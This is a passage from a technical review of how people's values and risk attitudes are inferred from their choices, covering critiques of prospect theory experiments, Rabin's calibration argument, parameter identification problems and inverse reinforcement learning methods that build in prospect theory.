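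Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the critics' result depends on using the median. At the mean, the participants who made no mistakes still misvalued mirrors in the direction of prospect theory on every task that measures the fourfold pattern or loss aversion. About 75 per cent of their departures from expected value were in that direction, for both mirrors and lotteries, and their errors on the two remained correlated. Oprea added that the questions were meant to train participants, who had to correct each mistake before going on. The error rate fell sharply from one question to the next.

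The point about training is fair and weakens the claim that three quarters of the sample were confused when the valuations began. The other evidence is weaker. On the list from $0 to $25, random picks exceed the expected value nine times in ten for a 10 per cent chance of $25, and three times in four for a 25 per cent chance. Carelessness alone could therefore produce a figure of about 75 per cent. People who are careless with mirrors will probably also be careless with lotteries, which would create a correlation between their answers to the two. The incoherent answers suggest that some of the participants who made no mistakes were careless too.

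Simple choices between two options provide a better test, since random answers there push the result towards an even split. Wu ran such a test, again comparing lotteries with mirrors. About half the participants took the lottery with a 10 per cent chance, fewer than one would expect from prospect theory. But people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones, and the probability made no difference with mirrors.

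A further comment, Sohn's *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* (2025), criticizes the valuation method itself. It reports that 55 per cent of subjects valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25, and that the rest valued mirrors much closer to their true worth. Data Colada reports 21 per cent for what looks like a similar test, so the two figures need to be reconciled before anyone relies on the 55 per cent.

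*Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (Wakker, 2025) raises a separate objection. It accepts that riskless choices can show the same patterns but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky had called the theory's consequences "normatively unacceptable" in 1979 and had derived it from general principles of perception, such as how people judge brightness or temperature relative to what they are used to. On this view, difficulty helps explain probability weighting and loss aversion, and finding them in riskless mirrors supports the theory.

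Oprea's position is closer to this than the paper's title suggests. Oprea's *Reply to Data Colada [124]* still treats prospect theory as a description of behaviour, and says the experiment favours one long-standing interpretation of it, in which people use shortcuts because valuing a lottery is hard. The two still disagree about what "preference" should cover, which affects whether an analyst should treat such choices as evidence of what people want.

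In March 2025 Oprea promised a fuller reply once the critics' comment was published. The critics revised the comment that July, as Wu (2025) announced in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*. They kept its conclusion and now argue explicitly that noisy answers produce the fourfold pattern, loss aversion and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries.

Current evidence suggests that risk has an effect of its own, and that price lists exaggerate this effect when many participants are careless. Some caution about the 1992 parameters is therefore warranted, because they also came mostly from lists of sure amounts. But Tversky and Kahneman used medians, which a careless minority affects much less than it affects means.

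### Predicting choices against rival models

A theory can fail a strict test and still predict most choices well. In *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) compared cumulative prospect theory with the best possible prediction from the same description of a gamble. For the prices people put on simple two-outcome gambles, the theory achieved about 95 per cent of the possible improvement over expected value, so a rival theory could do little better on this narrow task.

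In *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making*, Peterson and colleagues (2021) collected choices on almost 10,000 problems, covering a much wider range of gambles, and trained neural networks on them under different restrictions. Some networks kept the structure of prospect theory but could learn any shape for the value and weighting functions. In others, the value of a gamble could also depend on the gamble it was paired with, which prospect theory does not allow once the reference point is fixed.

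The networks with this extra freedom predicted best. The researchers then built a simpler model that predicted almost as well. It contains a few value and weighting functions, and the features of each problem determine how much each function counts. Its success suggests that prospect theory's components are useful but that no single set of curves fits every problem.

Enke and Shubatt offer one reason for this in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity* (2023). They built measures of how hard a problem is and applied them to a million decisions on 11,000 problems. People chose much more randomly when a problem was complex. Complexity explained more of their estimated errors than the difference in value between the two options did, and including it substantially improved the fitted models.

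This conflicts with the usual Boltzmann-rational rule, which gives a person the same precision η on every problem. Suppose a complicated gamble is better than a sure amount by 1, and its complexity lowers a person's precision from 1 to 0.5. The person will choose the gamble 62 per cent of the time instead of 73 per cent. An analyst who assumes a precision of 1 will conclude that the gamble is better by only about 0.5, and will mistake the difference for risk aversion. Enke and Shubatt warn of this kind of spurious result.

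More recent models have no built-in theory at all. *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) further trained an existing language model on over 10 million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, including experiments on risky choice. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the behaviour of new participants better than specialised cognitive models did in almost every experiment.

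For reward inference, such a model is useful mainly as a benchmark for measuring how much of people's behaviour a theory leaves unexplained. It contains no separate reward function that an analyst could extract and apply under new conditions. Prospect theory separates values from the process of choosing, which can justify some loss of accuracy.

### Stability across tasks and time

Analysts who estimate a person's parameters from one set of choices usually want to apply them to another. Glöckner and Pachur (2012), in *Cognitive Models of Risky Choice*, tested whether this works by fitting cumulative prospect theory to each participant's choices in two sessions a week apart. All the parameters were correlated between sessions, most clearly in a simple version of the theory with few parameters. Individual parameters also predicted a person's choices better than one fixed set for everybody,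 and better than expected value or several simple rules of thumb.

The parameters are less stable when the task changes. *The Risk Elicitation Puzzle* (Pedroni et al., 2017) measured the risk attitudes of 1,507 people with six methods. The methods gave different estimates of how much risk a given person would accept and of which people were more cautious. The fitted parameters of cumulative prospect theory were no more consistent. The results varied partly because participants changed strategies between methods.

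The two results are compatible if the parameters describe how a person handles a particular kind of problem. Psychologists still dispute whether loss aversion is mainly a stable trait or a response to circumstances, and *Three Theories of Choice and Their Psychology of Losses* contrasts theories of each kind. An analyst who estimates λ from a person's bets and uses it to interpret their insurance purchases is treating loss aversion as a stable trait, which the evidence from changing tasks does little to support.

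## Inferring utilities from the gambles a person accepts

An analyst who assumes expected utility must explain a person's attitude to risk entirely by the curvature of their utility function. Under this assumption, the function must flatten as the amounts grow if the person gives up money on average to avoid a gamble, and steepen if they pay extra to gamble. If the person is instead weighting outcomes by more or less than their probabilities, the analyst will mistake the effect of that weighting for curvature.

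Suppose a woman values money linearly, so that $100 is worth exactly twice as much to her as $50, but weights probabilities by the 1992 function. She prices a 50 per cent chance of $100 at $42 and a 1 per cent chance at $5.53. The analyst assumes that an amount x has utility x^α and that she doesn't weight probabilities. Her price and the gamble then have equal utility, so price^α = p × 100^α, which gives

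α = ln p ÷ ln(price ÷ 100)

The coin flip gives an exponent of 0.80, which means risk aversion, and the 1 per cent chance gives 1.59, which means risk seeking. Other probabilities give other exponents:

| Chance of $100 | Her price | Inferred α | True α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5.53 | 1.59 | 1 |
| 5% | $13.16 | 1.48 | 1 |
| 50% | $42.06 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 95% | $79.32 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 99% | $91.16 | 0.11 | 1 |

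With an exponent of 1.59, $100 is worth about 1,500 times as much to her as $1, but with an exponent of 0.11 it is worth less than twice as much. Neither exponent predicts her other choices. If the analyst knew only what she would pay for the coin flip, he would expect her to pay 32 cents for the 1 per cent chance. If he knew only what she would pay for the 1 per cent chance, he would expect her to pay $65 for the coin flip.

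Fitting one exponent to the prices for both the coin flip and the 1 per cent chance hides the problem. Minimising the squared errors in dollars gives an exponent of 0.81. The analyst will conclude that she is mildly risk averse and that the $5.53 was a mistake. Asking her the same questions again would confirm the 0.81, but a different mix of gambles would change it.

### Why curvature can't explain the refusal of small gambles

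The example relied on a particular weighting function. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin published a more general argument based on one ordinary observation. Suppose a person would refuse a coin flip to win $11 or lose $10 at any level of wealth. If the curvature of their utility function is the only reason, they must also refuse some extremely good gambles.

If we define the utility of the first $11 above the person's present wealth as 1 unit, their refusal of the flip implies that the $10 just below their present wealth is worth at least 1 unit too. Each of those $10 is therefore worth, on average, at least 10 per cent more than a dollar of the gain. If the utility function flattens as wealth rises, the full $11 just below present wealth is worth at least 1.1 units.

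The person would also refuse the flip if they were $11 richer. The second $11 above present wealth is therefore worth at most 10/11 of a unit, the third at most (10/11)², and so on. An unlimited prize is worth no more than

1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units

In the other direction, each $11 is worth at least 1.1 times the $11 above it. A loss of $99 therefore costs at least

1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁹ = 14.9 units

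So this person would refuse any coin flip that could lose them $100, even if the prize were a billion dollars. Hardly anyone would do that. An analyst who fitted a utility curve to the person's refusal of a small bet, and then used it to choose their investments, would keep them out of almost anything that might lose money.

Loss aversion explains the small refusal without this consequence. If the person values gains and losses linearly but weights losses by a λ just above 1.1, they will refuse to risk $10 to win $11 but will risk $100 for any prize above about $110. With a λ of 2.25 and no probability weighting, they would need a prize of $225 to risk $100.

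### The objection about wealth and income

In the calibration argument, a person's refusals at many levels of wealth are evidence about a single utility curve over wealth. Cox and Sadiraj objected that expected utility theory doesn't require such a curve. A person's utility might instead depend on income, meaning the amounts won or lost. Refusals at every level of wealth would then show only how the utility function behaves near zero income.

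Wakker (2005), in *Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin's calibration theorem*, replied that utility of income is the same thing as reference dependence. In the classical theory, only final wealth counts, so adding $100 to a person's wealth and subtracting it from every prize leaves their choices unchanged. If utility depends on income, the same shift can change their choices. Rabin had named loss aversion as the likely cause of the refusals, so on this reading, those who raise the objection accept his conclusion.

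Part of this dispute is over what "expected utility" means, and an analyst needs to know the person's baseline under either definition. But there is also evidence against a smooth utility curve over income with a fixed baseline of zero. *Resolving Rabin's paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Cox and colleagues offered 41 German students sums between €3,000 and €110,000, with a small chance, settled at a casino, that the payment would be real. Most students preferred the sure sum to a coin flip that would add €110 to it or take €100 away. All the outcomes were gains, so to explain these choices, a curve over income would have to flatten as absurdly as a curve over wealth.

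Probability weighting can also explain why a person refuses the $11 flip, without needing a reference point. A person with linear utility refuses it whenever the weight on a 50 per cent chance is below 10/21, or 0.476, and the 1992 curve gives 0.421. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, argued that calibration arguments like Rabin's also apply to such theories. Bleichrodt and colleagues consider the assumptions behind that proof implausible, especially the one about how people treat the other risks they face.

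They therefore tested the explanations on 77 students in Rotterdam. When offered a coin flip between winning €11 and losing €10, 88 per cent refused. The researchers then measured the probability to which each student gave a decision weight of one half when every outcome was a gain. It averaged 0.63. If probability weighting without a reference point fully explained the refusals, students should have accepted the gamble once the chance of winning rose to that level, but 74 per cent still refused. When the researchers instead corrected for probability weighting that could differ between gains and losses, the chance of winning stayed near one half and 87 per cent refused.

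In the final test, the students chose between the same final amounts in two versions. When one outcome was presented as a loss from an added payment, 78 per cent took the safe option, compared with 62 per cent when every outcome was presented as a gain. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that loss aversion alone causes Rabin's paradox. The difference shows that the reference point matters, but it is only 16 percentage points, and most students avoided the gamble even when no outcome was presented as a loss. Probability weighting could account for many of those choices. On the 1992 weighting curve, a 52 per cent chance of €21 is worth only about €9 to someone with linear utility, less than the sure €10 the students were offered.

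### Running prospect theory backwards

The obvious remedy is to infer values with prospect theory as the behavioural model. If V is the value that the theory gives an option, the Boltzmann-rational probability of picking option A over option B is

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−η × (V(A) − V(B))))

The likelihood of a person's record is the product of these probabilities for the choices they made. The analyst looks for values of the curvature α, the loss aversion λ, the weighting parameters, the precision η and the reference point that make the record probable, or combines the likelihood with a prior. However, several of these unknowns can explain the same pattern of choices.

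**Curvature and probability weighting.** The price of a chance p of a single prize is

price = prize × w(p)^(1/α)

For the coin flip, linear utility with a weight of 0.42 gives the same price as an exponent of 0.80 with a weight of 0.50. Adding gambles with other probabilities doesn't help if the analyst lets the weighting function take any shape, because for every α, the function w(p) = (price ÷ prize)^α fits all the prices exactly. The 1992 formula gives a single estimate of α because it permits only certain shapes, so that estimate depends on the formula being right.

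Gambles with two prizes can distinguish between the explanations. For an even chance of $100 or $50, the first person would pay about $71 and the second about $74. But this $3 gap is small compared with the noise in the prices people give, so an analyst would need many such questions to detect it.

**Loss aversion and choice precision.** Suppose a person with linear utility and no probability weighting accepts a coin flip between winning $20 and losing $10 73 per cent of the time. A loss-aversion coefficient λ of 1.8 with a precision of 1 fits this exactly, but so does a λ of 1, meaning no loss aversion, with a precision of 0.2. If the win is twice the loss in every flip observed, the two parameters can't be estimated separately, however widely the stakes vary. A flip to win or lose $20 would distinguish the two explanations, because the person would almost never accept it under the first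 and would accept it half the time under the second.

Choices between two losing gambles cannot separate λ from the choice precision η, because λ multiplies the value of both options and only the product of λ and η can be estimated. An analyst who assumes the same precision for gains and losses will therefore mistake a person who takes more care when money is at risk for one who is loss averse.

In accept-reject tasks, where a person says yes or no to one gamble at a time, a habit of saying no can also be mistaken for loss aversion. Someone with a λ of 1, a precision of 0.2 and a habit of saying no that lowers the log-odds of acceptance by 1 will accept the $20 and $10 flip half the time. An analyst who leaves the habit out of the model will infer a λ of 2. Walasek and Stewart reported in 2015 that they could make loss aversion disappear or reverse in choices of this kind by changing the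 range of gains and losses on offer, and in 2021 they argued that accept-reject tasks can't give an accurate estimate of an individual's loss aversion. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, found that people look more loss averse when the safe option is the status quo, as it is in accept-reject tasks.

The estimate of λ also depends on the rest of the model. At the point where a person is indifferent to a mixed gamble, Brown and colleagues show that

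λ = (weight of the gain ÷ weight of the loss) × (utility of the gain ÷ utility of the loss)

where the utility of the loss leaves λ out. Someone who is indifferent to a flip between winning $200 and losing $100 has a λ of 2 if utility is linear and the weights are equal, but 1.7 with the 1992 weights and curvature. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, raise this problem against several papers that had found no loss aversion for small stakes. Those papers used a measure that diminishing sensitivity and probability weighting can distort.

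Suppose a person takes a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100 or nothing, and doesn't distort the probabilities. If their reference point is zero, there are no losses, and the choice implies a utility exponent of 0.76 or lower. If they already count the $40 as theirs, the flip offers a gain of $60 or a loss of $40, and a loss-aversion coefficient λ of 1.5 or more explains the choice without any curvature in utility.

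Wakker proves a stronger result for a person who always takes the sure amount as the reference point and whose value function is steeper for every loss than for any gain. Leaving probability weighting aside, this person will be risk averse in every choice between a gamble and a sure amount, even if the value function steepens as gains grow. Under these conditions, we can't tell from risk aversion whether the person values additional money less as they get more. Wakker suspects that loss aversion causes most observed risk aversion, and that economists have inferred too much curvature because they left out loss aversion.

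To find out which reference points people use, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2017) fitted a model with several candidates to choices from an experiment with large stakes. The most common were the status quo and the security level, which is the highest amount a person can guarantee through their choice. Only 20 per cent of participants used an expectations-based reference point of the kind Kőszegi and Rabin propose. In the $40 example, the status quo is zero and the security level is $40, so an analyst would explain the same choice in opposite ways depending on which of the two they assumed.

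Similar ambiguities arise in sequential tasks. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* that even when the reward for each step is known, a person's choices in these tasks do not fully determine their attitude to risk.

### How well analysts can recover the parameters

Researchers can check a fitting method by simulating choices from known parameters and seeing whether the method recovers them. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, ran such a test and found that the theory can produce loss aversion without λ when gains and losses have separate exponents. With an exponent of 0.80 for gains, 0.95 for losses, and a λ of 1, a loss of $100 weighs twice as much as a gain of $100, so a fitted λ of 1 doesn't mean that the person treats gains and losses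 alike.

Separate exponents also make λ depend on the currency unit, as Brown and colleagues point out. With exponents of 0.88 for gains and 0.80 for losses, a λ of 2.25 in dollars becomes 3.25 in cents, although the predicted choices are identical. Using one exponent for both removes the problem but assumes that gains and losses have the same curvature, which may be false.

The usual method fits each participant separately. Nilsson and colleagues proposed a hierarchical method that also estimates how the parameters vary across the group and uses this to adjust individual estimates, so that an implausible value based on a few noisy choices moves towards the group's typical value. *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* reports that a related method made individual estimates significantly more reliable. But *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter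 estimation* compared separate and hierarchical fitting on choices that people made at two different times, and found that which did better depended on the measure.

Borrowing information from the group reduces noise, but it can't distinguish between combinations of parameter values that predict the same choices. It can also misrepresent unusual people, because it pulls the estimate for someone with no loss aversion towards the group average. The choice of gambles matters at least as much. *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation* finds that some values of the prospect theory parameters are easier to recover than others, that the difficulty of recovering one parameter depends on the values of the rest, and that both patterns vary with the experimental design. It proposes calculating, before collecting data, how much a change in each parameter would change the predicted choices.

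### Questions that make the decision weights cancel

Wakker and Deneffe published a different solution in 1996, the trade-off method. The analyst asks questions whose answers reveal the person's utility function however the person weights probabilities.

The method starts from an amount x₀ and two smaller amounts, a low one s and a higher one S. The analyst looks for the amount x₁ that makes the person indifferent between two gambles:

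- a chance p of x₁, otherwise s
- a chance p of x₀, otherwise S

The second gamble has the better consolation prize, so x₁ must exceed x₀ to compensate. If all the outcomes are gains, prospect theory gives

w(p) × u(x₁) + (1 − w(p)) × u(s) = w(p) × u(x₀) + (1 − w(p)) × u(S)

and therefore

w(p) × (u(x₁) − u(x₀)) = (1 − w(p)) × (u(S) − u(s))

The analyst then puts x₁ in the place of x₀ and looks for an x₂ that restores indifference. The right-hand side stays the same, and w(p) is the same positive number in both equations, so

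u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₀)

Each further question adds another step of equal utility. The analyst can assign the amounts utilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and draw the utility function through these points without knowing any decision weight.

If p = 0.5, x₀ = $100, s = $10 and S = $40, the woman with linear utility will name about $141, then $183, then $224. The steps are all about $41, so the analyst correctly concludes that she values money linearly. Without probability weighting, the steps would have been $30, but still equal. Knowing that her utility is linear, the analyst can also calculate the weight from the step size, as 30 ÷ (30 + 41.3) = 0.42. Someone with the same weights whose utility is the square root of the amount would name about $206, $350 and $532, and the analyst could infer the curvature from the widening steps.

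The weights cancel only if the amounts x₀, x₁ and so on remain the best outcomes in their gambles, because in the 1992 theory the weights depend on rank. Each answer is also used in the next question, so an early mistake affects the rest of the sequence. The method measures utility for gains and losses separately, which leaves λ undetermined. *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv, 2007) extends the method to connect the two parts and measure loss aversion without assuming a formula for the utility function.

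### Correcting answers to the standard questions

Decision analysts usually ask simpler questions. In the certainty equivalence method, a person names the sure outcome that is as good as a given gamble. In the probability equivalence method, the person says how likely a gamble's best outcome must be for the gamble to be as good as a given sure outcome. If people maximised expected utility, the two methods would give the same utilities.

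Suppose the woman with linear utility also has a λ of 2.25 and the 1992 weights for losses. If she is asked what sure amount she values as much as an even chance of $100, she treats every outcome as a gain and says $42. If she is asked what chance of $100 would make her give up a sure $50, she takes the $50 as her reference point, so she counts winning nothing as a loss and demands a 79 per cent chance. An analyst who assumes expected utility would infer a utility exponent of 0.80 from the first answer and 0.34 from the second.

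Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, proposed using prospect theory to correct such answers. They intended the correction for decisions such as choosing a treatment for a whole class of patients, where nobody can resolve the inconsistencies with each person individually. Whether the corrected utilities are a person's true ones depends partly on the paper's assumption that expected utility is the right standard for the final decision.

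The corrections follow from the theory. Let the worst outcome have a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. If the person treats all outcomes as gains, the sure outcome in the certainty method has the utility

U = w⁺(p)

where w⁺ is the weighting function for gains. In the probability method, the sure outcome is the reference point. The person is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

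w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U

where w⁻ is the weighting function for losses. Solving for U gives

U = w⁺(p) ÷ (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p))

With the 1992 medians, the corrections are substantial:

| Probability in the question or answer | Utility under expected utility | Corrected, certainty method | Corrected, probability method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
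| 50% | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The corrections reconcile the woman's two answers. They lower the utility of $42 from 0.50 to 0.42 and the utility of $50 from 0.79 to 0.50, and the new utilities are correct for someone who values money linearly.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker found in their experiment that the corrections removed the discrepancies between the two methods. Participants also answered trade-off questions, which provide a separate check. The researchers published the answers of the 48 people in their analysis; two others had refused to make trade-offs. For 47 of the 48, the last of the six trade-off steps was larger than the first, and the median step grew from 2 to 5. Their utility functions therefore flattened as outcomes improved, even with the decision weights cancelled out.

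The third amount in the sequence is halfway up the trade-off scale, so its utility is 0.50. The median participant demanded a 70 per cent chance in exchange for it, assuming that the numbered probability answers refer to the amounts with the same numbers and that the gambles span the whole sequence, as the labels suggest. The correction lowers the utility estimate from 0.70 to 0.42, which is closer to 0.50 but slightly too low.

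Individual answers to that question ranged from 20 to 99 per cent. The same correction turns these extremes into utilities of 0.15 and 0.91, both far from 0.50. Correcting with the 1992 medians can therefore improve the utilities for a group of patients but leave those of particular patients badly wrong.

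## Reward-learning algorithms that build in prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky developed prospect theory for single choices between gambles. Someone who drives to work or manages savings makes a series of choices, and each step brings its own reward. To fit the theory to such a person, a designer has to decide which amount counts as the gain or loss. With three rewards in a row, the gain-loss value function v could apply to

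- each reward: v(r₁) + v(r₂) + v(r₃)
- the total: v(r₁ + r₂ + r₃)
- each step afresh, including the value of what follows: v(r₁ + v(r₂ + v(r₃)))

With the 1992 medians (α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25), the three designs disagree even about rewards that are certain. Leaving out discounting, they give these values:

| Rewards | Each reward | Total | Each step afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 1 | 2.00 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
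| 1, then 1, then 1 | 3.00 | 2.63 | 2.51 |
| 3, then −2 | −1.51 | 1.00 | −2.53 |

A gain of 3 followed by a loss of 2 adds up to a gain of 1, so someone who judges the total will accept the pair, while someone who judges each reward separately will refuse it. If v is applied again at each step, loss aversion counts twice. It first turns the loss of 2 into −4.14, which leaves a shortfall of 1.14 after the gain of 3, and then it magnifies that shortfall.

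The design also affects what an analyst infers. Suppose a person with linear values and no probability weighting agrees to two coin flips in a row, each of which wins $200 or loses $100. If the person judges each flip separately, their λ can be at most 2. If they judge the total, they lose money only when both flips lose, so their λ could be as high as 3.

### Fitting the theory to surprises

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2019), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply v to something else, the difference between what a person expected and what happened. They model the person as learning by trial and error. For every action in every state the person has an estimate, Q, of what the action is worth. After each step they compute

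surprise = reward + δ × value of the best next action − Q

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the temporal difference. A standard learner adjusts its estimate Q in proportion to the difference. Ratliff and Mazumdar's learner passes the difference through v first, so with a λ above 1, a negative difference moves the estimate further than an equally large positive one. The estimate settles where the transformed differences average zero.

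For an even chance of $100 or nothing, with linear values and a λ of 2.25, this happens when 100 − Q = 2.25 × Q, so the gamble is worth $30.77. Under the 1992 theory with the same parameters, no probability weighting and a reference point of zero, it would be worth $50, because neither outcome is a loss. In the learning model, the reference point is the person's expectation, much as in Kőszegi and Rabin's model, so winning nothing is a disappointment. If the outcomes are certain, they no longer surprise the person once learnt, and two gains of 1 are worth 2.

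Ratliff and Mazumdar's algorithm infers the parameters of v rather than the rewards, which the analyst supplies along with the environment, the discount factor and a record of choices. The algorithm starts with a guess at the parameters, computes the settled Q values and converts them into Boltzmann-rational choice probabilities. It then changes the parameters in the direction that makes the recorded choices more probable, and repeats until the improvement is negligible. With an exponent below 1, v is infinitely steep at the reference point, which can make the calculation of that direction fail, so Ratliff and Mazumdar shifted the function slightly to keep its slope finite.

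They tested the method on simulated agents crossing a grid. One absorbing square gives a reward of 1, other absorbing squares give −1, and the remaining squares give 0.1 or −0.1. Each move goes in the intended direction 93 per cent of the time. They fixed the precision η at 4, trained agents with five sets of parameters, and recorded 1,000 journeys by each. They then compared the true and fitted choice probabilities by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for no overlap. The average distance was between 0.010 and 0.013 with the shifted function and between 0.015 and 0.047 with the original function, which also took much longer to fit.

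The fitted models reproduced the agents' behaviour closely. But Ratliff and Mazumdar compared only behaviour, not parameters, and several combinations of parameters can produce nearly the same choices. None of the five agents had a value function with exponents below 1 for both gains and losses, the shape Tversky and Kahneman found. An agent in another experiment did, and in that experiment they also fitted a deliberately wrong model. It succeeded, but it was only the shifted version of the right model, so this doesn't show that the method works when the model is seriously misspecified.

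An earlier version of the paper (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) has an additional example with ride-sharing passengers, in which the environment is built from a company's prices and travel times. It also notes that the method can represent probability weighting when an action has only two possible outcomes, but not in general. In both versions, the analyst sets the reference point, and the 2019 paper lists estimating it as an open problem.

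### Learning rewards from two-player games

Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020) infer rewards in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, unlike Ratliff and Mazumdar. In their setting, two people have to leave a room with obstacles by different doors without colliding. Neither knows for certain what the other will do, so every move is a gamble. The researchers apply cumulative prospect theory anew at each step, including the probability weights, which they rescale to add up to 1.

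The model also limits how deeply each person reasons about the other. A level-1 person assumes the other will adapt to their moves. A level-2 person assumes the other is at level 1 and will push ahead. When two level-1 people meet, each expects the other to give way, and they often collide.

In 100 simulations of each pairing, probability weighting helped pairs of level-1 people avoid collisions, because they gave too little weight to the likely event that the other would yield and so became more careful. Level-2 people gave too much weight to the unlikely event that the other would yield, so they took more risks and left the room safely less often. An observer who didn't know about the weighting might conclude that level-1 people cared more about safety than level-2 people.

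To infer rewards, the analyst supplies the environment and a set of recorded journeys. The algorithm starts by guessing each person's rewards and weighting parameter γ, and computes how people at each level would behave. It uses the journeys to update the probability that each person is at level 1 or 2, then adjusts the rewards and γ to make the observed moves more likely. It outputs 25 reward parameters and a γ for each person, along with their probable levels. The algorithm does not estimate the curvature α, which avoids the trade-off between curvature and probability weighting but requires the analyst to know α.

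The rewards learnt from 100 simulated pairs of journeys had correlations of 0.87 and 0.89 with the two people's true rewards. With a standard method that assumes risk-neutral choice, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.46. Tian and colleagues also identified the two people's levels correctly in 86 and 92 per cent of cases.

The comparison can't show how much prospect theory contributed, since the standard method also lacked the model of limited reasoning. It doesn't test loss aversion either. To guarantee that the calculation converges, the researchers made every reward at least 1, and even a collision earns a reward of 1. With a reference point of zero there are no losses, so λ has no effect.

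These simulated people also followed the assumed model exactly. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), Kwon and colleagues studied real participants, using cumulative prospect theory to model a robot's human partner. They reported that this model predicted people's choices under risk better than a Boltzmann-rational model did, and that it helped robots work with people more safely and efficiently. This is evidence that the theory can help a robot predict what a partner will do, but not that it lets the robot correctly infer what the partner values.

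### Learning a utility function for the total

Lazzati and Metelli apply a utility function to the total reward instead. They illustrate the idea with a choice between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. Someone who has already collected €1,000 may well gamble, while someone who has collected nothing may take the €50.

If v applies to each reward or afresh at each step, the best action in a given state doesn't depend on earlier winnings unless the state includes a record of them. The same is true of Ratliff and Mazumdar's learner. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a five-step problem with money at stake, depending on how much they had collected so far. Ten people's answers changed with the amount. The sample is small and atypical, but the result is a problem for any method that ignores past winnings. It doesn't show whether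 these people had a fixed utility function for the total or a reference point that moved as they won.

Lazzati and Metelli assume that the analyst knows the rewards and needs to find the utility function. Their model has no probability weighting, and it has no losses because all rewards are zero or positive. One of their algorithms checks whether a proposed utility function is compatible with the person's behaviour. The other finds a compatible function. It repeatedly computes the best behaviour under its current guess, then lowers the utility of total rewards that this behaviour reaches more often than the person did and raises the utility of those it reaches less often.

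Lazzati and Metelli construct cases where two utility functions perfectly fit the same behaviour in one environment but share no optimal policy once the transition probabilities or rewards change. Even in the original environment, a policy that is almost optimal under one function can be clearly bad under the other.

They also prove that an analyst who knows all of a person's optimal policies for every possible set of transition probabilities and rewards can identify the utility function uniquely, once its values at the lowest and highest totals are fixed. The result applies to problems with at least three states, two actions and two steps. Each environment tests the person's choices on a different gamble, and the full set covers enough gambles to determine the whole curve. No analyst can observe every environment, but each additional one can rule out some of the remaining functions.

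The proof assumes that the person maximises expected utility over totals. If the person weights probabilities, no single function will fit their choices across enough different environments, so the analyst would at least discover that the model is wrong.

### Good planning that looks like loss aversion

An analyst can also make the opposite mistake of finding a bias in someone who has none. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studied agents that value money linearly, weight probabilities correctly and plan optimally. The only special feature of their environment is that they can't recover if their wealth reaches zero.

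In one example, the safe action adds 1 to the agent's wealth. The risky action adds 24 with 65 per cent probability and otherwise subtracts 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The agent takes the risky action when its wealth is high, but takes the safe action when its wealth is below 30, because a single loss would ruin it and end all future gains.

In another example, wealth falls on average whatever the agent does. The safe action costs 16, while the risky action has a 40 per cent chance of adding 30 and otherwise costs 50, for an average loss of 18. The agent gambles when its wealth is within 16 of ruin, because the safe action would ruin it at once and a win would postpone ruin. The agent is therefore cautious when its prospects are good and takes risks when they are bad, which resembles the pattern that prospect theory predicts for likely gains and losses.

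Suppose an observer treats these as single choices and assumes linear values without probability weighting. Refusing the first gamble near ruin then implies a λ above 1.39, while accepting the second implies a λ below 0.86. The observer might attribute the difference to curvature and fit a gain-loss value function to both choices. The agent actually has a λ of 1 and no curvature, and the observer has missed the future cost of ruin.

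Chen also computed loss sensitivity, the fall in the agent's future prospects after a loss divided by the rise after a win. With wins and losses of equal size, a 65 per cent chance of winning and δ of 0.95, this ratio settles at 2.14 far from ruin, close to Tversky and Kahneman's loss-aversion parameter of 2.25. But far from ruin the agent always takes the risky action, as a person with no loss aversion would, because both changes in its prospects are tiny there. Chen warns against reading the ratio as an estimate of that psychological parameter and does not claim to explain human behaviour.

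The mechanism can't explain why students refuse to risk €10 in a laboratory, since losing €10 ruins none of them. It matters more in ordinary life. A tenant who has $300 and owes $295 in rent tomorrow has good reason to refuse a coin flip that wins $11 or loses $10. An analyst who knows about the rent can include it in the environment and infer the tenant's preferences correctly with the standard behavioural model. If the rent is missing from the data, a model with loss aversion will fit better than the standard one, and the analyst will wrongly attribute the refusal to the tenant's psychology. Observing the same person just after payday would help separate the two explanations.

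### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

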